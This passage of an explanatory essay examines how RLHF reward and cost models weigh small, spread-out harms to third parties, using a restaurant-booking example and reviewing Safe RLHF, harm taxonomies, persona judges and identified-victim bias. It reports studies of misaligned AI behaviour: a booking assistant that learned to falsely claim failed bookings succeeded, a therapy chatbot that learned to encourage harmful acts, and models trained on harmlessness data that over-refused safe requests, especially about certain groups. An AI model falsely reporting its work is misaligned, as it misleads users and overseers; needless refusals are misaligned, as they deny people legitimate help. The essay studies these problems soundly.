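Here R is a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness, C is a cost model trained on judgements of harm, and ν is a fixed weight. If C measured everyone else's losses in the same units as R measures the user's gain, ν would be the third-party weight λ, and B would score higher than A whenever ν was above 1/3. But each model's scale depends on how consistent its raters are. If one unit of R represents $10 of gain to the user and one unit of C represents $20 of loss to others, A's score exceeds B's by 2 − 3ν, and setting ν to 1 gives others' losses only half the weight of the user's gain. If C gives A and B the same cost, A scores 2 higher whatever ν is.

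The third method, Safe RLHF, sets a limit on harm and makes the assistant as helpful as possible within it:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le L$$

θ stands for the assistant's parameters, E for the average over prompts and responses, and L for the limit. Raters label each response safe or harmful and also rank responses by how harmful they are. The cost model learns from both, and its estimate of the chance that a response is harmful is σ(C), so a cost of zero marks the border between safe and harmful. During training, the developer maximises

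$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \mu\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - L\big)$$

where μ works like a price on harm. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when the average is below it. Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed values of ν, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low values sacrificed one goal for the other, and the moderate values 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable price.

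The researchers wanted every response to stay within the limit, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. In their last two rounds of training, the limit L was −3, which corresponds to about a 5% chance of a harmful label. Ten responses in a hundred could still have a cost of 6, making them almost certainly harmful, and the average would meet this limit if the other 90 had a cost of −4. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) says that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several later methods with stricter constraints. These make a model more likely to stay within the limit, but they don't change what counts as harm.

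The choice of method matters even when raters notice the restaurants' losses. Suppose they label both responses safe but rank A as the more harmful. A weighted sum gives that difference its usual weight. Under a limit, its weight is μ, which falls towards zero once the average response is safe enough. Small harms then lower the assistant's reward by almost nothing, so training does little to steer it towards B.

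In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) deliberately give small harms less weight. They object that simply adding the scores for different qualities lets high scores on one hide a terrible score on another. They double harmlessness scores below zero and replace a score r above zero with ln(r + 1), so improving an already safe response earns less and less. An AI judge found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on a plain sum in 75% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and about equally helpful.

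This protects people from severe harm, but could make diffuse harm count for less. Suppose response A scores 2 for harmlessness and response B scores 4, while A is one unit more helpful. B's total is 1 higher in the plain sum. After the transformation, the harmlessness gap shrinks from 2 to about 0.5, so A's total is higher.

### What counts as harm

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) includes the prompt used to have an AI judge label responses as harmful or not. The prompt lists much the same harms as the one in the previous section, including "offensive or discriminatory" responses and help with "a dangerous or illegal act", but also includes an instruction to use overall judgement. Reinforcement learning raised the share of responses that the judge labelled harmless from about 76% to 97%. This increase is little evidence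 about harms the prompt doesn't mention, such as the restaurants' losses.

A longer list of hazards covers more kinds of harm. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) covers only hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with severity levels adapted from Microsoft's content-safety service. Dai and colleagues use 14 categories, and their raters call a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) lists harmful actions and harmful effects separately, and takes the actions from AIR 2024, a classification based on government regulations and company policies.

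| List | Length | Closest match for a restaurant's lost income |
|---|---|---|
| *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* | 4 categories | None |
| Dai and colleagues | 14 categories | Unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, if the rater considers surplus bookings dishonest |
| Li and colleagues, actions | 16 categories | Economic harm |
| Li and colleagues, effects | 15 categories | Financial loss, which includes lost income |

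Only the list of effects clearly covers small, lawful harms. Lists of harmful actions mostly name conduct that people already consider wrong, whereas diffuse harms often come from acceptable things that many people do. The list of effects also covers the diners, because it includes passing emotions such as frustration.

### A $50 threshold

Even a list that covers lost income will miss the harm if each person's loss is too small to count. Suppose a response counts as harmful only when someone loses $50 or more. Response A passes because nobody loses more than $10, although the total loss is $60. Advice that costs 1,000 people $49 each also passes, although the total loss is $49,000.

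A $10 threshold would catch the restaurants' losses but miss the diners' losses, however many diners there were. A $1 threshold would catch both, but it would also catch a user who books the last free table and leaves the next caller to look elsewhere. Developers who used the $1 threshold would risk the needless refusals described earlier.

Developers could instead apply the $50 threshold to the total, and A would fail. Raters would then have to estimate how many people a response affects. A fixed limit on the total also ignores benefits, so it would reject advice that gained the user $10,000 and cost everyone else a total of $60.

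### Labels collected from provocations

Harmlessness data also contain few requests like the one for a restaurant table. For Anthropic's dataset, crowd workers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and then picked the more harmful of two responses.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the resulting dataset and sorted the provocations into ten topics, including racist language, theft, violence, privacy, drugs and harmful pranks. Many of these involve harm to third parties, but usually from conduct that is plainly wrong. The helpfulness conversations covered topics such as cooking, history and holidays. The only topic the two parts shared was talk between the worker and the assistant.

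The auditors then read 400 of the responses that workers had chosen as less harmful, devised three categories, and applied them to a random sample of about 4,200:

- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem.
- 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense.
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won because the alternative was worse.

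Only one person labelled each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain. But a developer who treats every winning response as harmless will be wrong much of the time. The dataset also doesn't record severity, so a question about alphabet soup counts as much as one about a violent crime.

To see what models learn from these data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models that had not had extensive safety training. The table shows how often each refused unsafe and safe requests after training on the helpfulness data alone or on the full dataset.

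| Model | Unsafe requests refused, helpfulness data only | Unsafe requests refused, full dataset | Safe requests refused, helpfulness data only | Safe requests refused, full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 61% | 0.1% | 34% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44% | 0.1% | 16% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 63% | 0.1% | 26% |

Models trained on the harmlessness data learned to refuse harmful requests, but they also refused many safe ones. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". The auditors suggest that the models learned to associate some groups with harm because those groups came up often in the provocations. When they removed all conversations whose prompts named such groups, GPT-2's refusal rate fell to 23% for safe requests, but it also fell to 49% for unsafe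 ones.

These figures overstate how often the models refused out of caution, because the researchers counted any response containing phrases such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even if the model had not understood the request. Still, labels meant to protect particular groups made the models less useful to people asking about those groups.

Later projects also start from risky requests. Dai and colleagues mostly used prompts from public safety datasets, then added successful attacks on their own models. This is a sensible way to study severe harms, which would rarely appear in a random sample of everyday requests. But training a cost model mainly on such prompts gives it few examples of the side effects of ordinary advice. A developer could fill this gap by also asking raters the harm question about a sample of ordinary conversations.

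### Does adding harmlessness data help?

Separate harmlessness labels can greatly reduce the harms that the data cover. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of a model's responses that raters considered harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%, and both human raters and GPT-4 rated the model more helpful. When Dai and colleagues trained on single overall preferences instead, helpfulness improved but harmlessness improved much less. The test prompts came from the same 14 categories, public datasets and attacks, so these results don't show how the model would handle a restaurant booking.

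Harmlessness data were much less effective in a 2024 study by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, who trained models on ratings from simulated users. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft and domestic violence when users seemed to want approval. A booking assistant whose booking tool always failed learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Mixing in Anthropic's harmlessness data or data from the Safe RLHF project rarely helped much, even when Anthropic's data made up most of the training data. In one version of the therapy task, the added data improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity but didn't stop the harmful advice.

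They also had another language model filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the therapy task, the filter caught most of them, but the chatbot still learned the behaviour. Among the conversations that passed, slightly worse advice still earned higher ratings than harmless advice, and the chatbot extrapolated to advice the filter would have removed. A $50 threshold could fail the same way. If raters consistently prefer advice that costs strangers $10 to advice that costs them nothing, an assistant might learn to give advice that costs them far more.

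This study shows that a model can pass tests for familiar harms and still cause other kinds. It doesn't measure how well harmlessness data protect third parties, because its users were language models and most of the harm was to those users.

A more recent method judges the response instead of deciding whether to refuse the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, compares models trained this way with models trained to refuse. The newer models' unsafe responses tended to be less severe, but that comparison covers only responses already classed as unsafe, which would exclude response A.

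### Recording how bad, how likely and how many

Graded labels avoid a single cut-off between harmless and harmful. In the PluriHarms study, Li and colleagues argue that yes-or-no labels lead researchers to collect clear-cut cases and neglect borderline ones. They had a language model write 11 versions of each risky prompt, from harmless to plainly harmful, and chose prompts mostly from the middle of the range. People's average ratings broadly followed the intended levels (correlation 0.59), even though individual raters' scores can be unstable.

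However, their scale runs from asking about the weather in Seattle (0) to asking how to traffic children across borders (100). Surplus restaurant bookings would score close to zero on it, and a low score can't show whether they affect 24 parties or 24,000. Other recent scales separate some parts of a harm but don't count the people affected:

- *MME-Safety* (2026) has GPT-4o score severity from 0 to 10. Minor, reversible harm gets 1 to 3, and lethal or catastrophic harm gets 7 to 10.
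- *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 7, but the likelihood is that of harm to the user.
- OpenAI's safe-completions paper combines severity and the likelihood of real-world harm in a single four-level scale.

SafetyAnalyst comes closest to recording everything that matters in the restaurant case. A language model lists everyone whom a response might affect, the actions that could harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. It then labels every effect by likelihood, severity and whether it is immediate. On average it lists about ten affected parties even for harmless requests, which could help a rater who hadn't thought of the other diners. The system adds up the effects as follows:

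$$H = \sum_{\text{parties}}\;\sum_{\text{actions}}\;\sum_{\text{effects}} \gamma\, W_{\text{action}}\, W_{\text{likelihood}}\, W_{\text{severity}}\, W_{\text{immediacy}}$$

H is the harmfulness score, each W is a weight between 0 and 1, and γ discounts delayed effects and benefits. Benefits count as negative harm.

Li and colleagues chose the weights that best reproduced the labels on 500 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Minor harms got almost no weight, as did harms with less than a 30% chance of occurring. A benefit counted for less than 8% of a comparable harm. These weights reflect a dataset built around harmful requests and attempts to get past safety rules, and a developer can change the weights.

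With the original weights, the restaurant case would nearly vanish. Suppose the losses arise like this:

| Affected | Number | Chance of a loss for each | Loss if it happens | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 4 | 5% | $200 | $40 |
| Other diners | 20 | 10% | $10 | $20 |

Both losses fall in the lowest band of likelihood, so SafetyAnalyst would count almost none of the $60. Giving that band more weight wouldn't be enough, because "other diners" would probably appear as one party whether there were 20 or 20,000. The severity labels also depend on how many people are affected. A minor harm is defined as "isolated" and a substantial one as "widespread", so neither label fits a loss of $1 to each of a million people.

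The released system also scores requests, on the assumption that the assistant will comply. Responses A and B answer the same request, so they would get the same score unless a developer adapted the system to score responses. It takes about six seconds per request, compared with a fifth of a second for a simpler classifier. This delay matters less for labelling training data than for screening live conversations.

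A label suited to losses spread across many people would record the number of people affected, the chance of a loss and its size as separate estimates. The developer could multiply them and use the product as the cost C in the weighted sum. Rough estimates would be enough to distinguish advice that costs thousands of people $10 each from advice that costs four people $10 each, but they might not settle closer cases such as the restaurant bookings.

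## Can personas and AI judges speak for people who are absent?

A rater who reads a list of harms, or labels a response as harmful, still judges the harm as an outsider. A rater given a third-party persona, whether a person or a model, judges the response as someone affected by it would. For example, one rater could judge as a restaurant owner with an empty table, and another as a diner who couldn't get a table.

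### People who speak for later generations

Future Design, a research programme that began in Japan, assigns some members of a group to speak for people who haven't been born yet. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested the idea with students at Kochi University of Technology. Groups of three, each representing one generation, took turns choosing between two sums of money to share, with ten minutes to decide. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, both sums would be 900 yen lower for every later group.

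In seven of the twelve sequences, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the later groups. This spokesperson still got a share of the current group's money, and so had a financial reason to ignore the instruction. Groups with a spokesperson took the smaller sum 21 times out of 35 (60%), compared with 7 times out of 25 (28%) for groups without one.

Ten of the 33 spokespeople who stated a final view didn't do the job, because they backed the larger sum. But having a spokesperson also affected the other members' choices. In groups with a spokesperson, 54% of the other members backed the smaller sum, compared with 28% of people in groups without one. The effect was largest in groups with at least one member whom a questionnaire classed as less generous. None of the nine such groups without a spokesperson took the smaller sum, compared with 13 of the 21 that had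 one.

The evidence is weaker than a sample of 60 groups would suggest, because each group could see what earlier groups in its sequence had chosen. Among the twelve groups that went first, five of the seven with a spokesperson took the smaller sum, compared with one of the five without. This is the same pattern, but twelve groups are too few to rule out chance. Kamijo and colleagues add that students may have wanted to please the professors running the experiment, and that they could see the later groups in the waiting room. Raters of AI responses, by contrast, never see the other people a response might affect.

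Hired raters usually work alone, so versions without a discussion are more relevant to them. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), each person took the next generation's perspective before choosing for their own generation. This made the sustainable choice 15.8% more likely, according to *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

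Kuo and colleagues surveyed 950 people in Taiwan. About half imagined travelling to 2050, wrote down what they found there, and read that they now represented future generations. This group was 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the rest to prefer each of four carbon taxes to no carbon tax. But their answers didn't commit them to paying any tax, and the instructions also reminded them that today's emissions affect the future climate, which strongly hinted at the expected answer.

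Other tests have been less encouraging. Kuo and colleagues cite a study in Bangladesh in which spokespeople made a difference in rural areas but had little effect in cities, and another in which imagining the future did not increase donations to environmental organisations. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two preregistered studies, with 3,174 participants, in which people made more sustainable choices for future members of their own group than for outsiders. A spokesperson may not always be necessary. *When money is not enough* (2026) describes two large experiments on sharing a common resource in which simply knowing that a later generation would be affected changed what people did.

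To rate AI responses, a developer could form panels of three raters and tell one of them to speak for the restaurants and the other diners. That would be expensive. Kochi's groups talked for nearly six minutes when they had a spokesperson. At $20 an hour, three raters would cost almost $6 per comparison, or about $585,000 for 100,000 comparisons. An AI judge could fill the spokesperson's role for much less.

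### Judging a response as each person affected

With an AI judge, the developer would repeat three steps for every pair of responses:

1. List the kinds of people and organisations that the responses affect.
2. Have the judge estimate, from the position of each, what they gain or lose under response A compared with response B.
3. Combine the estimates into one verdict.

A standard list of categories can help with the first step. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sorts those harmed by a system they never used into individuals, organisations, communities and society as a whole. One of its examples is a magazine that unknowingly receives submissions written by AI. In the restaurant case, the judge should identify the restaurants (organisations) and the other diners (individuals).

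Some evidence suggests that models can identify people a group has forgotten. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) built a tool that follows a discussion and contributes what absent stakeholders might say. They tried it in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Participants and facilitators said it raised perspectives they hadn't considered, though some of its contributions were too general. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tool changed any decision.

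The second step depends on what it means to speak for somebody. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes an AI delegate, which reflects what people would say, from an AI trustee, which judges what is good for them. A diner who finds no table doesn't know that another customer booked five, and so might have no complaint for a delegate to pass on. A trustee would count the lost dollar anyway. A developer needs a trustee for harms that the victims never notice, although a trustee can be wrong about what people want.

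The third step has a pitfall, because the verdict depends on how the developer combines the judgments from different roles. For example, the judge might take the roles of a user who gains $20 from A, a restaurant that loses $10, and a diner who loses $1.

| Rule | Result for A compared with B | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Each persona has one vote | 1 vote to 2 | B |
| Add up the three estimates | 20 − 10 − 1 = +9 | A |
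| Multiply each estimate by the number of people it stands for, then add | 20 − (4 × 10) − (20 × 1) = −40 | B |
| Do the same, but give the user four times the weight of anyone else | 80 − 40 − 20 = +20 | A |

Adding up the three estimates counts every persona equally but leaves out three restaurants and nineteen diners, just like a rater who cares about one member of a group and ignores the rest. Voting only happens to pick the better answer here. If A were worth $200 to the user, it would still lose by two votes to one, even though it would leave everyone together $140 better off.

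The calculation a developer needs is

$$S = u - \lambda \sum_k n_k c_k$$

where u is the user's gain, k stands for each kind of third party, n_k is how many of them there are, and c_k is the average loss to each. λ is the third-party weight, as before. The last row of the table is equivalent to a λ of 1/4, and the developer has to choose λ openly instead of leaving it hidden in the number of personas.

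The counts don't have to be exact. If λ is 1, A and B tie when the advice affects one restaurant and ten diners, so a judge who guesses three restaurants and a dozen diners will still pick B. Double counting could be a bigger problem. If the list includes "the restaurant", "the owner" and "the manager", the judge may subtract the same $10 three times.

### Do AI judges favour identified victims?

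A judge that gives more weight to one person with a story than to many people without one would distort the estimates in the second step. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tests 16 language models for this bias, using ten experiments and 51,955 trials. Most of the experiments adapt the studies by Small and colleagues and by Kogut and Ritov. The model is told it has earned $5 and chooses how many whole dollars to give.

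The first experiment compared what models gave for a child, described by name, age, home and a short life story, with what they gave in response to statistics about millions of people. On average, they gave $4.06 for the child and $3.79 in response to the statistics (d = 0.22), but there were large differences between models.

| Model | Identified child | Statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
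| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, after instruction tuning | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, before instruction tuning | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Eight of the 16 models gave significantly more to the child. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 gave significantly less. Claude Opus 4.6 gave only five cents less, which could be chance (p = 0.08).

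Raiyan describes the average effect as about twice the one in people (d = 0.10), but the comparison is weak. The human figure is disputed, since the best replications found almost no effect. And for a model, d measures the gap relative to how much its answers vary between runs and wordings, rather than how much individuals differ. That variation may be very small, so a gap of five cents can produce a d of −0.30. The average also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Llama model, which gave the full $5 maximum every time and so had no room to show a preference. Without them, the average rises to d = 0.27.

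The two Llama 3 70B results matter most for the argument about ratings. Instruction tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it often includes training on preference ratings. Raiyan suggests that RLHF amplified the bias by rewarding the sympathetic answers that raters like. But this is only one pair of models, and instruction tuning involves more than ratings. The smaller Llama pair can't confirm the result, because the untuned model often failed to answer in the required format and the tuned one always gave $5.

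### What changes a model's answer

Asking a model to reason first made the bias worse, except when the instructions told it to think about lives saved and total welfare.

| Instruction | Identified child | Statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step about the situation and what a donation would do | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings and daily suffering | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
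| Think about lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

The utilitarian instruction in the last row removed the gap mainly by raising gifts for the statistical victims, which is what a developer would want. But it commits the developer to a λ of 1, as the veil of ignorance with equal odds does. The instruction to think about feelings is closest to what a persona does, and it left a bigger gap than no instruction.

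Teaching the models about the identifiable victim effect increased their bias. They could nearly always explain the effect when asked, but after reading about it they gave the child as much as before and the statistical victims 18 cents less. Raiyan likens this to what Small and colleagues found, but the participants in that study instead gave less to the girl. Even when the models read that favouring identified victims was irrational and that they should treat cases consistently, an effect of d = 0.27 remained.

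Another experiment showed models both causes together and asked how much of $5 to give each. On average they gave $2.47 to the child and $1.28 to the general fund, and kept the rest. Raiyan concludes that comparing the causes directly weakened the bias, because the amount models gave when they saw only the child differed little from the amount they gave in the joint condition. But models gave the child $1.19 more than the general fund when they saw both causes, and only 16 cents more when they saw one cause at a time. Developers therefore can't rely on a side-by-side comparison to make an AI judge impartial.

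The models' donations also didn't rise with the number of victims. The models gave $3.29 on average for one victim and $2.38 for three million. Equal amounts would make sense, since a fixed sum buys about the same help in either case, but giving less to the larger group is hard to defend. When they read full descriptions of the patients, they gave $3.60 for one and $3.59 for eight. These results are a good reason to have the judge estimate one diner's loss and ordinary software multiply it by 20.

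In nine of the ten experiments, Raiyan prompted the models to answer as study participants, "naturally and honestly as a person would". The models may have been imitating likely human reactions, and an AI judge with a different prompt might behave differently. No experiment required a model to choose the better of two responses. Raiyan ran the experiments in March and April 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated them on newer models.

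### When a persona makes the victim too vivid

A persona presents a statistical victim as a particular person. The diner who gave up looking for a table, previously just a figure in a list of harms, becomes someone with an evening to plan. This may correct a rater's neglect of the harm to the diner, but it may also lead the rater to give that harm too much weight.

A small emotional detail can reverse a model's moral judgment. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that adding "sleepless nights and anxiety" to a case about banning a controversial user from a social media platform fully reversed the preference of some GPT-4 and Claude models. Models may also think better of people because they are victims. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), models rated a victim's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point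 scale than that of a comparable non-victim. This bias was generally at least as large as people's.

If personas exaggerate each person's loss, multiplying by the number of people multiplies the exaggeration too. In the earlier case where restaurants refill most of their tables, other people lose $17 in total, and A is better by $3. If the personas overstate every loss by half, the total becomes $25.50 and the judge picks B. The developer then trains the assistant to withhold useful advice because of exaggerated harm.

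Leaving out the life story should help. Raiyan varied how much a model knew about a person in need. Adding an age raised the average gift by 38 cents, but adding a sex, a name and a home town lowered it again, and only a full story raised it back. So a prompt could ask what "a diner who finds the restaurant full" typically loses, without adding that they had planned an anniversary dinner.

### Do models know what absent people think?

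An unbiased judge could still be wrong about restaurants and diners. Researchers have tested something similar by giving models descriptions of real people and comparing the models' survey answers with the people's own.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined four public datasets of this kind. Models predicted average answers fairly well but differences between individuals poorly. In one dataset, questions to which people gave higher answers on average also tended to get higher answers from the model (a correlation of 0.77). Once the researchers subtracted the average answer to each question, the models' predictions explained 2% to 11% of the remaining variation. Guessing the average answer of the other participants would have predicted each person's answers better than the model did.

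Longer descriptions of the person helped only a little. The model explained 0.1% of the variation in that dataset with no description, 2.2% with demographic details, and 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier survey answers.

For the restaurant case, averages may be enough, because the total loss is the average loss multiplied by the number of people. But a high correlation shows only that the model puts questions in roughly the right order, and its estimate for any one question could still be far off. Creating 20 diner personas instead of one wouldn't help much either. In three of the four datasets, the models' answers were only about half to two-thirds as spread out as people's, so the 20 personas would largely repeat one another.

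Models do exaggerate differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models' answers with real answers to surveys in the United States and 63 countries. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. In a test like one a marketing team might run, the models made gaps between groups two to four times too large. The more capable models were no better. The study covered demographic groups, not occupations, but a model told to play a restaurant owner could easily express more anger about cancellations than most owners feel.

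Models also overstate hardship. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared people's and models' answers about how difficult life is for members of various groups. For groups defined by race, or by race and gender together, outsiders rated life as harder than members did, and models rated it as harder still. For every group, the models' answers were also less varied than people's. If the same happens with third parties, a developer who simulates 20 diners would get much the same aggrieved response from each.

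Letting the personas debate is unlikely to supply the missing variety. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that language models start without the differences in perspective that make human deliberation valuable, and that simulated discussions tend to drift towards the model's own default views. The rules of discussion can also affect the outcome. *AGORA* (2026), a study of transit planning, has models propose, criticise, vote and revise in assigned roles to see how much a decision depends on those rules. It doesn't present the models as realistic citizens.

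An AI judge may work better without a role. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research showing that models describe the range of opinion in a group more accurately than they imitate its members. A developer could therefore ask the judge what share of diners would lose something from the advice, and how much, instead of telling it "you are a diner". A few hundred real diners and restaurant owners could answer the same questions, and the developer could correct the judge's estimates wherever they differ from the real averages.

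### A test for those who can never answer

Animals can't rate a response or complain about a persona that misrepresents them. ANIMA, formerly called the Animal Harm Benchmark, is another way to check whether a model takes them into account. *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026) uses a version with 50 questions on topics such as farming, fishing, pets and laboratory research. Each question comes with two answers that acknowledge the concern for the animal in almost the same vocabulary. One sides with the animal, while the other might accept a trade-off or leave the matter to individual choice. The researchers measure which answer the model assigns a higher probability to.

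Because both answers mention the animal, a model can't do well just by recognising the subject. The same design would suit the restaurant case, where both answers could mention the restaurants and the other diners but only one would advise against the surplus bookings. This would distinguish an assistant that gives third parties some weight from one that has only learned to mention them.

Brazilek and Dunn tested two models that had only learned to predict text, and both preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Further training on 100 short passages changed how strong that preference was. In the smaller model, confident claims, moral vocabulary and emotional words strengthened it, while hedged language and concrete sensory detail weakened it. Most of these effects were in the same direction in a larger model, though several were too small to be certain. Both the wording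 and the facts in text about absent parties can therefore influence a model before anyone rates its responses.

They also cite an earlier experiment in which training on helpfulness data weakened a concern for animals that researchers had trained into a model. If the argument about ratings is right, we should expect something like this, since data about what helps a user contain little reason to consider anyone else. But the researchers had added that concern deliberately, and attitudes a model learns from a vast body of ordinary text might be harder to weaken.

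ANIMA can't show how much weight animals should have, because its researchers decided which answers were right. A model that always sided with the animal, however much that harmed people, would get full marks. A version for restaurant bookings would need some questions where the user's gain outweighs the harm to others and some where it doesn't. Unlike animals, restaurant owners and diners could also check the answer key.
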